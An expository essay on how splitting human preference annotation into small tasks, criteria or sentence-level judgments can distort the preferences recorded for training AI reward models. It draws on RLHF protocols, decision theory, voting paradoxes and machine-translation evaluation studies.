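# What splitting annotation into small tasks does to the human preferences it records

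## From a human preference to a batch of small tasks

In preference annotation, people judge an AI system's outputs, usually by choosing the better of two, so that a developer can train the system on their judgments. The people a developer pays or recruits to do this are called annotators or raters, and each recorded judgment is a preference label. Developers rely on these labels mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging, whether a refusal was warranted, or whether advice suits the person who asked.

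Researchers who collect human preferences need many labels, and they can't ask one person how an assistant should answer everything, so they split the work into small tasks. A micro-task is a unit of work that a worker can finish in seconds or minutes without seeing the larger job. A macro-task is the same work given whole to one person. "Which of these two replies is better?", asked about a stranger's request, is a micro-task. The corresponding macro-task is harder to picture, but it would be something like having a person who has the problem read both replies in full, check the facts and weigh everything that matters before choosing. The preference people record in the micro-task may differ from the one they would have reached in the macro-task.

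### What becomes of one choice

Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant to help her write to her landlord because she wants to leave two months before her lease ends. The model produces two replies. Reply A is short and tells her to check her lease for an early-termination clause before writing. Reply B is a warm, well-written letter, ready to send. An annotator who has never met the tenant reads the request and both replies, and picks B.

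What the developer stores is small. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the standard form: a prompt, two responses, and a label that equals 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The annotator's reasons do not survive, nor do any doubts, unless the protocol asks for them. (The protocol is the full set-up of a labeling task: what the annotator sees, what question they answer, how long they have, and who they are.)

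The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these records. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. From then on, the developer uses this score in place of an annotator's judgment, because no workforce could judge every reply the assistant writes during training. Last, the developer trains the assistant to write replies that score well, so the annotator's click about one letter slightly affects how the assistant answers every request that resembles the tenant's. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

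The usual link between clicks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

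This description assumes a lot about annotators. Everything a person cares about in a reply must reduce to a single number. Their mistakes must be random and must become rarer as the gap between the two replies' numbers grows, at the same rate for every pair. All annotators must share the same numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people depart from this. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the spread of preferences among them.

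Limited attention creates another gap between choice and score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice, which Bradley-Terry equates with the score gap, as η + βΔ. Δ is the real difference in value between the two replies, which an annotator would act on after taking in everything relevant. β is how much of that difference the annotator picks up in the time and with the information available. η is a pull towards whichever reply looks better at a glance, for example because of its format or its position on the screen.

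Invented numbers can illustrate the tenant's case. Reply A is much better, since a missed clause could cost her two months' rent, so let Δ be 3 in its favor. Seeing this takes some knowledge of leases, so let β be 0.1. With no pull either way, the log-odds are 0.3 and 57% of annotators choose A. The same percentage would choose the better of two nearly equal replies with a Δ of 0.3 and full attention. Xing calls the first case hard because hidden and the second hard because close, but a Bradley-Terry reward model treats them alike. In the tenant's case, a pull of 0.5 towards the friendlier letter lowers the log-odds to −0.2, so most annotators choose the worse reply.

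Making up for low attention can take far more labels. In Xing's analysis, the number needed to tell which reply is better grows with 1/β², where β is attention, so attention of 0.1 requires a hundred times as many labels as full attention, even when nothing biases annotators toward the worse reply. Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times. A beats B 52 times and C 53 times, while B beats C 65 times because C's flaw is easy to spot. When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks by total wins, so it places B, with 113 wins, above A, with 105, even though A won most of its comparisons against both B and C.

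Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and found more circularity than chance would produce. No single set of scores can represent circular votes, so this is evidence against the formula from real AI preference data. It is weaker evidence for inattention, because voters with different tastes could produce a similar pattern.

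### Two documented protocols

Few developers describe their labeling in detail, but Meta did for its 2023 chat model. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches. For each one, the annotator wrote a prompt, received two responses from different model variants, and had to choose one by Meta's criteria. They then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta chose two-way comparison over other formats because it allowed the widest variety of prompts.

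Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety as separate jobs, with separate guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. Both models used a Bradley-Terry loss with an added margin that pushed the two responses' scores further apart when the annotator had marked a stronger preference. On comparisons held back from training, the helpfulness model picked the annotator's favorite 80.7% of the time among "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% among "negligibly better" ones, which is close to chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to annotators' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar responses. Some of those pairs may have been hard because the difference was hidden from the annotator, but the labels don't show how many.

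Meta filtered both the annotators and their preferences before training on this dataset. Annotators had to pass four tests, one of which asked them to grade and rank answers to 31 questions. To pass that test, they had to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26. In the safety data, Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. These rules may be sensible for building a product, but they mean that the "human preference" in this dataset partly reflects Meta's own preferences.

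Two years later the chip company NVIDIA published *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose protocol gives annotators much more to do. The dataset contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Most of the differences from Llama 2 look like attempts to fix the weaknesses of judging with a quick click. Three to five people judge each item independently. Questions about science go to people with degrees in the subject, and code goes to people who have worked as software engineers. Annotators may search the web but not use a chatbot, and they must explain each preference in a sentence or two.

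Under the guidelines, annotators rate each response on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They should then base their preference on overall helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third. If the two responses seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Changing the source of the prompts had the opposite effect. Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they at least knew what they had meant. NVIDIA took its prompts from collections of real conversations with chatbots, which makes them more realistic but leaves the annotator to guess what someone else wanted. In longer conversations, NVIDIA had also replaced the assistant's earlier turns with text from other models, so the user's follow-up question was a reaction to something the annotator never saw.

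By 2026 some developers had greatly reduced their use of human annotation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes dropping the conventional reward model, which required extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the model itself judges responses using rubrics, and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a response, such as accuracy or tone, often with a weight for each. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖ·sₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ its weight. People still contribute judgment to such a system, but more of it goes into choosing the criteria and weights. OpenAI still has hundreds of contractors who read real users'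 prompts, summarize what they think each user wants and rate the replies, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*.

### Where the cuts fall

These protocols cut the judgment in three places: in what the annotator sees, in the time they have, and in the criteria they apply.

The annotator normally sees the conversation and two responses, but not the tenant's lease, her finances, or what happened after she sent the letter. A test on AI preference data suggests that this missing material matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes having the same annotators label three comparable sets of items under different conditions. Labels made from the conversation and responses alone raised the reward model's benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the type of task and the qualities wanted in an answer,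 and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other AI models to consult. The 3.2-point gain is hard to attribute to context alone, because some of it may come from the judgments of the AI models that the annotators consulted.

Splitting annotation into small tasks can also limit time, so an annotator may have all the relevant text on the screen but no chance to use it. A worker who is paid per task or timed has a reason to judge by the features that are quickest to check. NVIDIA's written justifications help counter this, because writing 50 words on each of two responses takes minutes rather than seconds, which makes the task a micro-task only in a loose sense.

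Splitting by criteria replaces one overall verdict on an item with several verdicts on aspects of it. Llama 2's division between helpfulness and safety is a coarse example. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a finer division, in which annotators score each response on points such as factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the responses overall. They can see a model's analysis of the user's intent as they work, so part of the interpretation has been done before they start.

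The pieces also often go to different people. With 6,400 annotators and three to five per item, each NVIDIA annotator handled an average of roughly twenty or thirty of the items that survived filtering. None of them records a view of how the assistant should behave in general. Pooling their judgments can produce patterns that none of them would recognize. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two votes to one.

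### The case for splitting

Splitting has advantages, and the best-known direct test came out in its favor. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave each of 110 crowd workers an arithmetic, sorting or transcription job, none of which involved AI preference data. Each worker did the job both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. In the arithmetic job, workers either totaled a ten-item receipt shown all at once or saw one line at a time and added it to a running total. In the sorting job, they ordered seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, either by dragging the lines into place or by comparing two at a time. In the transcription job, they typed out about 30 seconds of an audiobook, either in one go or in five clips cut at natural pauses.

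The split versions took longer overall, though not for transcription, where people seem to have been stopping and starting the audio on their own. Workers made fewer errors with the split versions in all three jobs. On average, 77% preferred the split format, and workers rated it as less mentally demanding. Interruptions also seemed to slow people down less when the work was split. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps let workers write down part of their thinking instead of keeping it in their heads, and that the split format made everyone use one sound strategy, whereas the strategies people chose for themselves varied in quality.

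The sorting task is the most relevant to preference labeling because it has the same form. Both show people two items, ask which ranks higher, and build an order from the answers. Sorting worked because the order existed beforehand. A line with six odd numbers outranks a line with four no matter who is looking, and if a line with eight outranks the line with six, it must also outrank the line with four. The researchers chose their tasks partly because the tasks "have clear correctness criteria", which let them measure error as the difference between a worker's answer and the right one.

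Splitting the work also lost very little information. The running total contained everything needed for the next addition, and one worker did every piece of a job, so workers didn't have to pass anything on to each other. Cheng and colleagues warn that many complex tasks have no obvious structure for dividing them. Their result supports splitting a task when the parts are nearly self-contained and somebody can check the combined result. It doesn't show how splitting would affect a judgment about the tenant's letter.

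### What would count as recording a preference correctly

Unlike the total on a receipt, a preference can't be checked against a correct answer, and the usual substitutes measure something else. The most common substitute is agreement among annotators. NVIDIA's dataset has very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect), but that was after Wang and colleagues had discarded outlying answers and removed the items on which even the three closest annotators were far apart. They removed those items partly because they considered them too subjective, although a preference dataset is meant to record subjective judgments. Annotators can also agree because they all missed the same detail, such as a clause in a lease. Meta tested for agreement with the developer, but this shows whether annotators have absorbed the guidelines, not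 what they prefer.

Asking annotators again does not necessarily settle what they prefer, because their answers can change. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favored the same response in only 68% of them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that methods for eliciting preferences tend to assume well-defined, consistent preferences with some random noise on top, and asks whether the "true" values under the noise correspond to anything real. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that people construct many preferences while answering, in which case those values may not be real.

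A more demanding standard is the considered preference, which is what a person would prefer after seeing the relevant information and having time to think. Philosophers and economists have long used versions of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) includes it as one possible target for AI, an agent that does what I would want "if I were rational and informed" rather than acting on the preferences my behavior reveals. Xing's Δ is a similar but formal standard, except that it measures value by the criterion the developer intends, which need not be the annotator's own.

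*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) objects to this standard because people may not want to be governed by calm reflection, full information and freedom from pressure, and some feel their true preferences show in the heat of the moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts informed preferences as a partial solution. They cover people who learn new facts, but give no guidance when a person's values change without the person becoming better informed. The paper on social choice raises a political worry that whoever has the power to correct answers towards "true" values can use it to remove inconvenient ones.

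The standard is still useful for judging a labeling protocol, because researchers can test for departures from it without knowing the right answer. They can give some annotators the usual small task and others more context, more time or a free choice of criteria, then compare the labels. A difference does not prove the slower answer right, since extra material can steer people as well as inform them, and an annotator who has to write a justification may pick whichever reply is easier to justify. But if the annotator in the tenant's case hears about the termination clause, thinks for ten minutes and switches to reply A, then the stored label was a poor guide to what that annotator would want the assistant to do, even though it recorded the click accurately.

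## When a judgment can be split without loss

Splitting the receipt job did no harm because a receipt's total is the sum of its lines. A preference can be split the same way if the overall judgment behaves like a sum, meaning that what each criterion adds doesn't depend on the rest of the response. Decision theorists worked out when preferences have this form long before chatbot annotation began.

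### The additive form

Multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision theory that deals with choices involving several criteria, writes the sum as

u(x) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a response and xᵢ is its level on criterion i. The function uᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the tenant gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4. Reply A is accurate but curt, so it scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, for a total of 0.66. Reply B scores 0.4 and 1, for a total of 0.64, so she narrowly prefers A. One annotator could have supplied the accuracy scores and another the warmth scores, without either judging a reply as a whole.

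Scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores can reproduce a person's overall preferences only if they satisfy mutual preferential independence, meaning that her preferences over any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. Gérard Debreu published the central result in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa covered it in their 1976 textbook. Smith and Dyer (2021) state in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, for three or more criteria, an additive function exists if and only if this condition holds. Two criteria need a further condition on how the person trades one against the other. The theorem also assumes that the criteria vary smoothly. For yes/no criteria, independence is still necessary but may not be enough.

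Under independence, an annotator can ignore whatever two responses have in common. If the tenant prefers an accurate, curt reply to a warm, vaguer one when both are a line long, she must also prefer it when both fill a page. This is a stronger condition than separability, which requires only that the better level of each criterion stay the same whatever the levels of the others. The tenant could always want more accuracy and more warmth, which is separable, and still choose the warm reply when both are short and the accurate one when both are long. No additive score would then fit her preferences, because length changes how much accuracy she would give up for warmth.

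### A dose without a question

Separability can itself fail, and splitting then causes a worse error. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a painkiller. The answer may state a dose (D), ask what other medicines the person takes (Q), do both, or do neither. Stating a dose without asking is dangerous because the drug might interact with another medicine. If the answer also asks, the dose is its most useful part. The table gives one person's invented values for the four possible answers, and the least-squares additive scores if all four are equally common.

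| Answer | Value | Closest additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.75 |
| Dose only | 0 | 1.25 |
| Question only | 3 | 4.25 |
| Both | 6 | 4.75 |

In an additive score, stating a dose must add the same amount whether or not the answer asks the question. But stating a dose lowers the value from 2 to 0 when the answer doesn't ask the question and raises it from 3 to 6 when it does. The amount would have to be both negative and positive, so no choice of weights can reproduce the order. The closest fit adds half a point for stating a dose, so it ranks the dangerous answer, which states a dose without asking the question, above the one that does neither.

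If annotators have to say whether stating a dose is good without seeing the rest of the answer, their judgment depends on what they imagine the rest to be. Adding more annotators won't help, because none of them is making a mistake.

One obvious repair is to add a term for the combination. The formula 2 − 2D + Q + 5DQ gives all four values exactly, where D and Q are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Another is to merge the two questions into one about how the answer handles dosing. Both repairs require somebody to notice that the two features interact. Ten yes/no criteria have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so nobody is likely to check them all.

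### Scoring one criterion at a time

Scoring each criterion separately can misrepresent people's preferences even when those preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a stretch of life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for how much they can spend. These preferences have an additive form, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if asked which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6. On the logarithmic scale that the sum uses, the halfway point is about 0.45.

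The difference can reverse a choice. With spending fixed, the person would naturally score quality from 0 (at 0.2) to 1 (at perfect health), and length by its square root from 0 to 1 (at 50 years). With equal weights, two years in perfect health average 0.6, and eighteen years at a quality of 0.4 average about 0.43. But the person's own values, calculated as quality times the square root of years, rank the eighteen years higher, at 1.70 to 1.41.

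The sum fails because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. To add up scores that people gave one criterion at a time, an analyst also needs what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Their example comes from decision analysis, but the condition looks doubtful for chatbot answers too. Making an answer clearer is presumably worth more if the answer is correct. An annotator who rates correctness and clarity separately from 1 to 5 cannot record that, and a developer who adds the ratings assumes that a gain in clarity is worth the same whether or not the answer is correct. Smith and Dyer note that hardly anyone who builds additive scores in practice asks people about the tradeoffs carefully enough to avoid assuming difference independence.

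The weights may also change from one request to the next. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the relevant criteria and their weights as dependent on the prompt and the pair of responses. For instance, accuracy matters far more than politeness when the question is about facts. An additive score could then be right for each prompt even if no single set of weights, such as a fixed rubric might use, is right for all of them.

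### Five consistent annotators and two winners

Suppose none of these problems arises. Five annotators compare responses A and B on three criteria, and each prefers the response that wins on more criteria, so everyone's preferences are additive with equal weights.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Tone | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
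| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A, 3–2 | A, 3–2 | A, 3–2 | B, 3–2 |

In Ostrogorski's paradox, response A wins the vote on every criterion, but response B wins the overall vote. The paradox originally concerned elections, in which a party can win even though a majority opposes each of its positions.

The overall vote leaves out how lopsided each preference was. Annotators 4 and 5 favor A on every criterion, while the other three favor B by only two criteria to one. When the criterion votes are counted separately, there is no record of which answers came from the same person, so the totals can't show that three of the five would choose B. A has nine of the fifteen criterion votes, which makes it the better choice for a developer who wants the response with the most points in its favor, but B is the response that most people would pick.

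The difference would carry over to a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 3–2 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, so a model trained on the overall labels would put B ahead by that much. If the developer instead trained one model per criterion and added the scores, A would lead by 1.22, which corresponds to 77% of annotators preferring A, when 40% actually do.

*On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that the strict version of the paradox, in which the overall winner loses on every issue, has a probability below 2% in large electorates with three issues. The probability is nearly zero with four issues, and the paradox can't occur with two. The small size of annotation panels doesn't make it more likely. It can't occur with three annotators and three criteria. With five annotators and three criteria, it occurs in 120 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns,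 so its probability would be 0.4% if every criterion vote were a coin toss.

A milder conflict is much more common. If three annotators judged three criteria by coin toss, the response that won most of the criteria would lose the overall vote in 72 of 512 patterns, or 14%. Conflicts are rarer with real annotators, because someone who likes a response will often favor it on every criterion. But 14% is high enough that a developer shouldn't assume criterion votes and overall votes are interchangeable.

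### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

The same trouble arises when everyone agrees on how the criteria combine. Suppose a reply is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe. One annotator considers it both, another accurate but unsafe, and a third safe but inaccurate. Two of the three call it accurate and two call it safe, but two reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of a university committee deciding on tenure for a candidate who has to be excellent in both teaching and research.

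The discursive dilemma leaves the group with answers that contradict each other, whereas in Ostrogorski's paradox the winner depends on the level at which votes are counted. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, argues that the two still have a similar structure and that the same procedure should handle both.

A better voting rule can't remove the dilemma. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, count everyone equally, settle every question, decide each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always give consistent answers.

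Groups usually resolve this conflict in one of two ways, and each has a counterpart in annotation. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on accuracy and safety separately and derives the verdict from the results, as when annotators score each criterion and a formula combines the scores. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the verdict and members keep their reasons private, as with an ordinary preference label. In the example, the premise-based procedure accepts the reply and the conclusion-based procedure rejects it. A group can also leave questions open unless a large majority agrees, but a developer who did this would have to discard many items.

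In some of List's calculations, the two procedures often disagree. If all combinations of judgments on two criteria are equally likely, the procedures disagree about a quarter of the time in large groups. If each person independently has a 65% chance of accepting each criterion, disagreement becomes almost certain as the group grows, because most people accept each criterion but only about 42% accept both.

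For questions of fact, List asks which procedure is more often right. Suppose the reply is accurate and safe, and each annotator has a 65% chance of judging each point correctly, independently of the other. A single annotator then has only a 42% chance of accepting the reply. A panel of five accepts it 58% of the time if it votes on each point and combines the results, but only 36% of the time if it votes on the overall verdict. Adding annotators raises the acceptance rate for voting on each point and lowers it for voting on the verdict. But if the reply fails on one of the two points, a panel this small wrongly accepts it 18% of the time when voting on each point, compared with 8% when voting on the verdict.

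Splitting does worse when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List imagines a space agency's experts judging whether a shuttle is safe. Suppose 60% of them believe it has a faulty part, but they divide evenly over which of three parts it is. The experts would ground the shuttle if they voted on whether it is safe, but they would let it fly if they voted on each part separately, because 80% would clear each one. Readers of a long answer may be in the same position if most of them find it misleading but each blames a different sentence.

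Whether to split a judgment about accuracy or safety can be decided, at least in principle, by whether people judge the parts or the whole more reliably. For taste, there may be no correct answer, and then the choice of procedure partly determines what the label means.

### Why adding up often works anyway

Additive scores have a surprisingly good record, given all these ways to fail. The classic defense is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which reviews attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. A proper linear model adds up the predictors using the weights that best fit the outcome, while an improper one takes its weights from a cruder source, such as intuition, or makes them all equal.

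At the University of Oregon, the psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants, and the faculty later rated those who were admitted. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.19. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48 with the same faculty ratings. In another study, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for an equally weighted sum of the same information. Dawes and a colleague also drew weights at random, fixing only whether each was positive or negative, and found that these models did about as well on average as models fitted to the judges' own decisions.

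Dawes explains this by arguing that people are good at choosing what to look at and coding it, but bad at combining the pieces. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the doctors' coded features did. This is a strong case for splitting, because the doctors had seen the relevant information but their overall ratings did not reflect it.

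Additive scores can also work when the true rule isn't additive. In one experiment, researchers gave ellipses a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and grayness, so each feature's effect depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while people who had practiced with feedback averaged 0.84.

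Unlike in the dose example, interactions in the ellipse formula changed how much a feature mattered but not whether more of it was better. Dawes makes this a condition, requiring that higher values of each predictor go with higher values of the outcome, whatever the other predictors are. If an answer with a dose but no question had been worth 2.5 instead of 0, adding a dose would have helped with or without a question, though less without one, and the closest additive score would have ranked all four answers correctly.

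Dawes also requires predictors on a common scale, and notes that the weights hardly matter as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated. Suppose one person gives accuracy twice the weight of warmth and another does the reverse. If accuracy and warmth are uncorrelated across responses, the two people's scores have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between their scores falls to 0.5 if accuracy and warmth are correlated at −0.5, and to zero if they are correlated at −0.8. The tenant's two replies trade one quality against the other, since the accurate one is curt and the warm one omits the warning. Many close comparisons probably do too, because a response that was better on everything would be an easy choice.

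Dawes is also hard to apply to preference labels because those studies checked predictions against something outside the judge's head, such as grades. If the developer wants to record the annotator's overall judgment, a formula that departs from it is wrong. The evidence is relevant if the developer wants the annotator's considered preference, which a quick overall verdict may estimate poorly. But nobody has a record of considered preferences to check against, so it is harder to compare the formula with the verdict.

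Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that even when every criterion has a fixed direction, a linear model's error can be as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor. The same is true of models that give each criterion its own curve or add interactions between criteria. These are worst cases, but people do use rules that sums represent poorly. In a kidney allocation study that Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to judge who should receive a kidney. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method cut the avoidable part of a linear model's error by as much as 69%. But the gain was small relative to the noise in the ratings, so the linear model was not much worse at predicting a single guest's overall score.

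Kitch and Shah also applied their method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score papers on contribution, soundness and presentation as well as overall. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the review process, applying that common rule to every reviewer would have changed nearly 16% of decisions. Reviewers' own ways of combining the criteria therefore affect decisions, though it is debatable whether they are biases or legitimate judgments.

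Even a formula that combines the criteria perfectly can't recover what the criteria leave out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, from joke upvotes to paper acceptances. They used choices people had already made instead of paying annotators. A model trained on both the full texts and the criteria predicted preferences better than one that had only scores on the written criteria. The written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

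Adding up criterion scores is therefore a reasonable default if each criterion always counts in the same direction, the list covers most of what people care about, and strength on one criterion doesn't usually come with weakness on another. It is safer for ranking existing responses than for training a model, because the students in Dawes's examples did not change to suit the formula, whereas a developer trains an assistant to produce whatever scores well. Spangher and colleagues found that preference models lost more of the preference missed by written criteria as they put more emphasis on those criteria. In the dose example, an assistant trained on the additive scores would learn to state a dose every time, because doing so gains half a point even where the person's own values count it as a loss of two.

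## Judging a part without the whole

The additive score in the dose example went wrong even though someone had valued all four answers in full. Developers often also split up the material, showing annotators one sentence of a document or one moment of a longer process. Those annotators may never see what their preference would have depended on. Some of the most direct evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers spent years judging texts one sentence at a time.

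### Sentences and documents

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, and their scores for the two kinds of translation showed no statistically significant difference. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether the missing context could explain this result, and had professional translators judge the same material.

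The translators compared a human and a machine translation of the same text and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four of them judged adequacy, meaning how well each translation expressed the Chinese original. Four others judged fluency from the English alone. They all rated both single sentences and whole articles of about eight sentences.

| What the translators judged | Human better | Tie | Machine better |
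|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 86 | 19 | 103 |
| Adequacy, documents | 104 | 22 | 74 |
| Fluency, sentences | 106 | 36 | 66 |
| Fluency, documents | 99 | 57 | 44 |

On adequacy, translators preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 untied sentence comparisons, which is not significantly different from chance. They preferred it in 104 of the 178 untied document comparisons, which is a significant preference. The machine's share of all adequacy ratings, including ties, fell from 50% for sentences to 37% for documents. On fluency, the human version was ahead for both sentences and documents, but the machine's share fell from 32% to 22%, mostly because the translators declared more ties.

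In a six-sentence article about a Chinese app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Somebody who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, but a reader of the whole article could think it was about three products. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent.

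Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve this. An annotator who sees only one sentence can't tell that it is inconsistent with another, so in Xing's model attention to that difference is zero and no number of labels is enough.

The experiment was small, though. The adequacy result for documents comes from four translators who judged the same 50 articles and agreed only slightly more often than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 across the four conditions. The translators don't seem to have been careless, because they caught nearly all the decoys with scrambled words.

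The sentence result for adequacy is weaker still, because it comes from only two translators. Läubli and colleagues left out the other two, who had rated sentences from articles they also read in full. One of the remaining translators preferred the machine in 57% of sentences and 52% of documents. The other preferred it in 42% of sentences and 20% of documents, so most of the drop between sentences and documents comes from one person. Including the excluded ratings would lower the machine's share for sentences from 50% to 43%. The direction of the effect is plausible, especially given examples like the app's name, but its size is very uncertain.

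### Showing the whole and scoring the parts

The system in that experiment is long out of date, and so is the practice of showing sentences in isolation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large yearly comparison of translation systems. In its plans for the latest round, WMT (2026) specified that annotators would see the surrounding document and compare several systems' translations.

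They use a protocol called Error Span Annotation, or ESA. As Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, describe it, the annotator highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and gives the text a score from 0 to 100. But the scores still belong to segments, which are usually a sentence or a paragraph long. The document's score is their average:

E(d) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

An annotator who notices three names for one app has to decide which segment to mark down, since two of the names might be acceptable if used consistently. If she takes 12 points off one segment of six, the document's average falls by 2. The errors she highlights don't record her reason either. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the 2026 evaluation produced 561,481 highlighted errors, none with a category that would distinguish a mistranslated word from a clash with an earlier sentence.

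Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether ESA scores reflect coherence at all. They took Korean translations of English news, social media posts and fiction, produced by nine machine systems and a human, and assembled mixed documents whose segments came from different translators. A mixed document can switch terminology or level of politeness between segments. Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgments, scoring segments in isolation, in coherent documents and in mixed ones, without knowing which kind of document they had.

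The average score was 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for segments in coherent documents and 86.9 for those in mixed ones, so coherence did not raise scores. In comparisons within the same annotator, the 90% confidence interval for its effect ran from −2.05 to +0.04 points. The translators also marked about the same number of errors in both kinds of document, and didn't mark more of them near the joins. But when three raters had to choose which of the matched passages read like the work of a single consistent translator, they picked the coherent one in 87% of trials.

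Kim and colleagues conclude that people notice the incoherence but ESA has no place to record it. The translators spent 61 seconds on a segment in a coherent document and 76 on an isolated one. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents, but only 20% for coherent ones. This suggests that context affected the scores somehow, even though it didn't raise the average.

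The translators may also have noticed the inconsistencies and not minded them much. The raters who did so well at spotting mixed passages were asked about consistency, not about which passage they preferred. The study covers one language pair and one protocol, and mixing systems leaves out other errors that depend on context, such as a pronoun that a single system resolves wrongly.

Context won't matter equally often in every text. Kim, in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, argues that sentences nearly always carry some contextual information but that this information rarely changes the judgment. Judging sentences separately could therefore be right most of the time and still miss what distinguishes two good translations. In the coherent documents that Kim and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0 and the human reference scored 91.8. These similar scores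 are weak evidence that Gemini's documents are as coherent as the human ones, because incoherent documents get the same scores.

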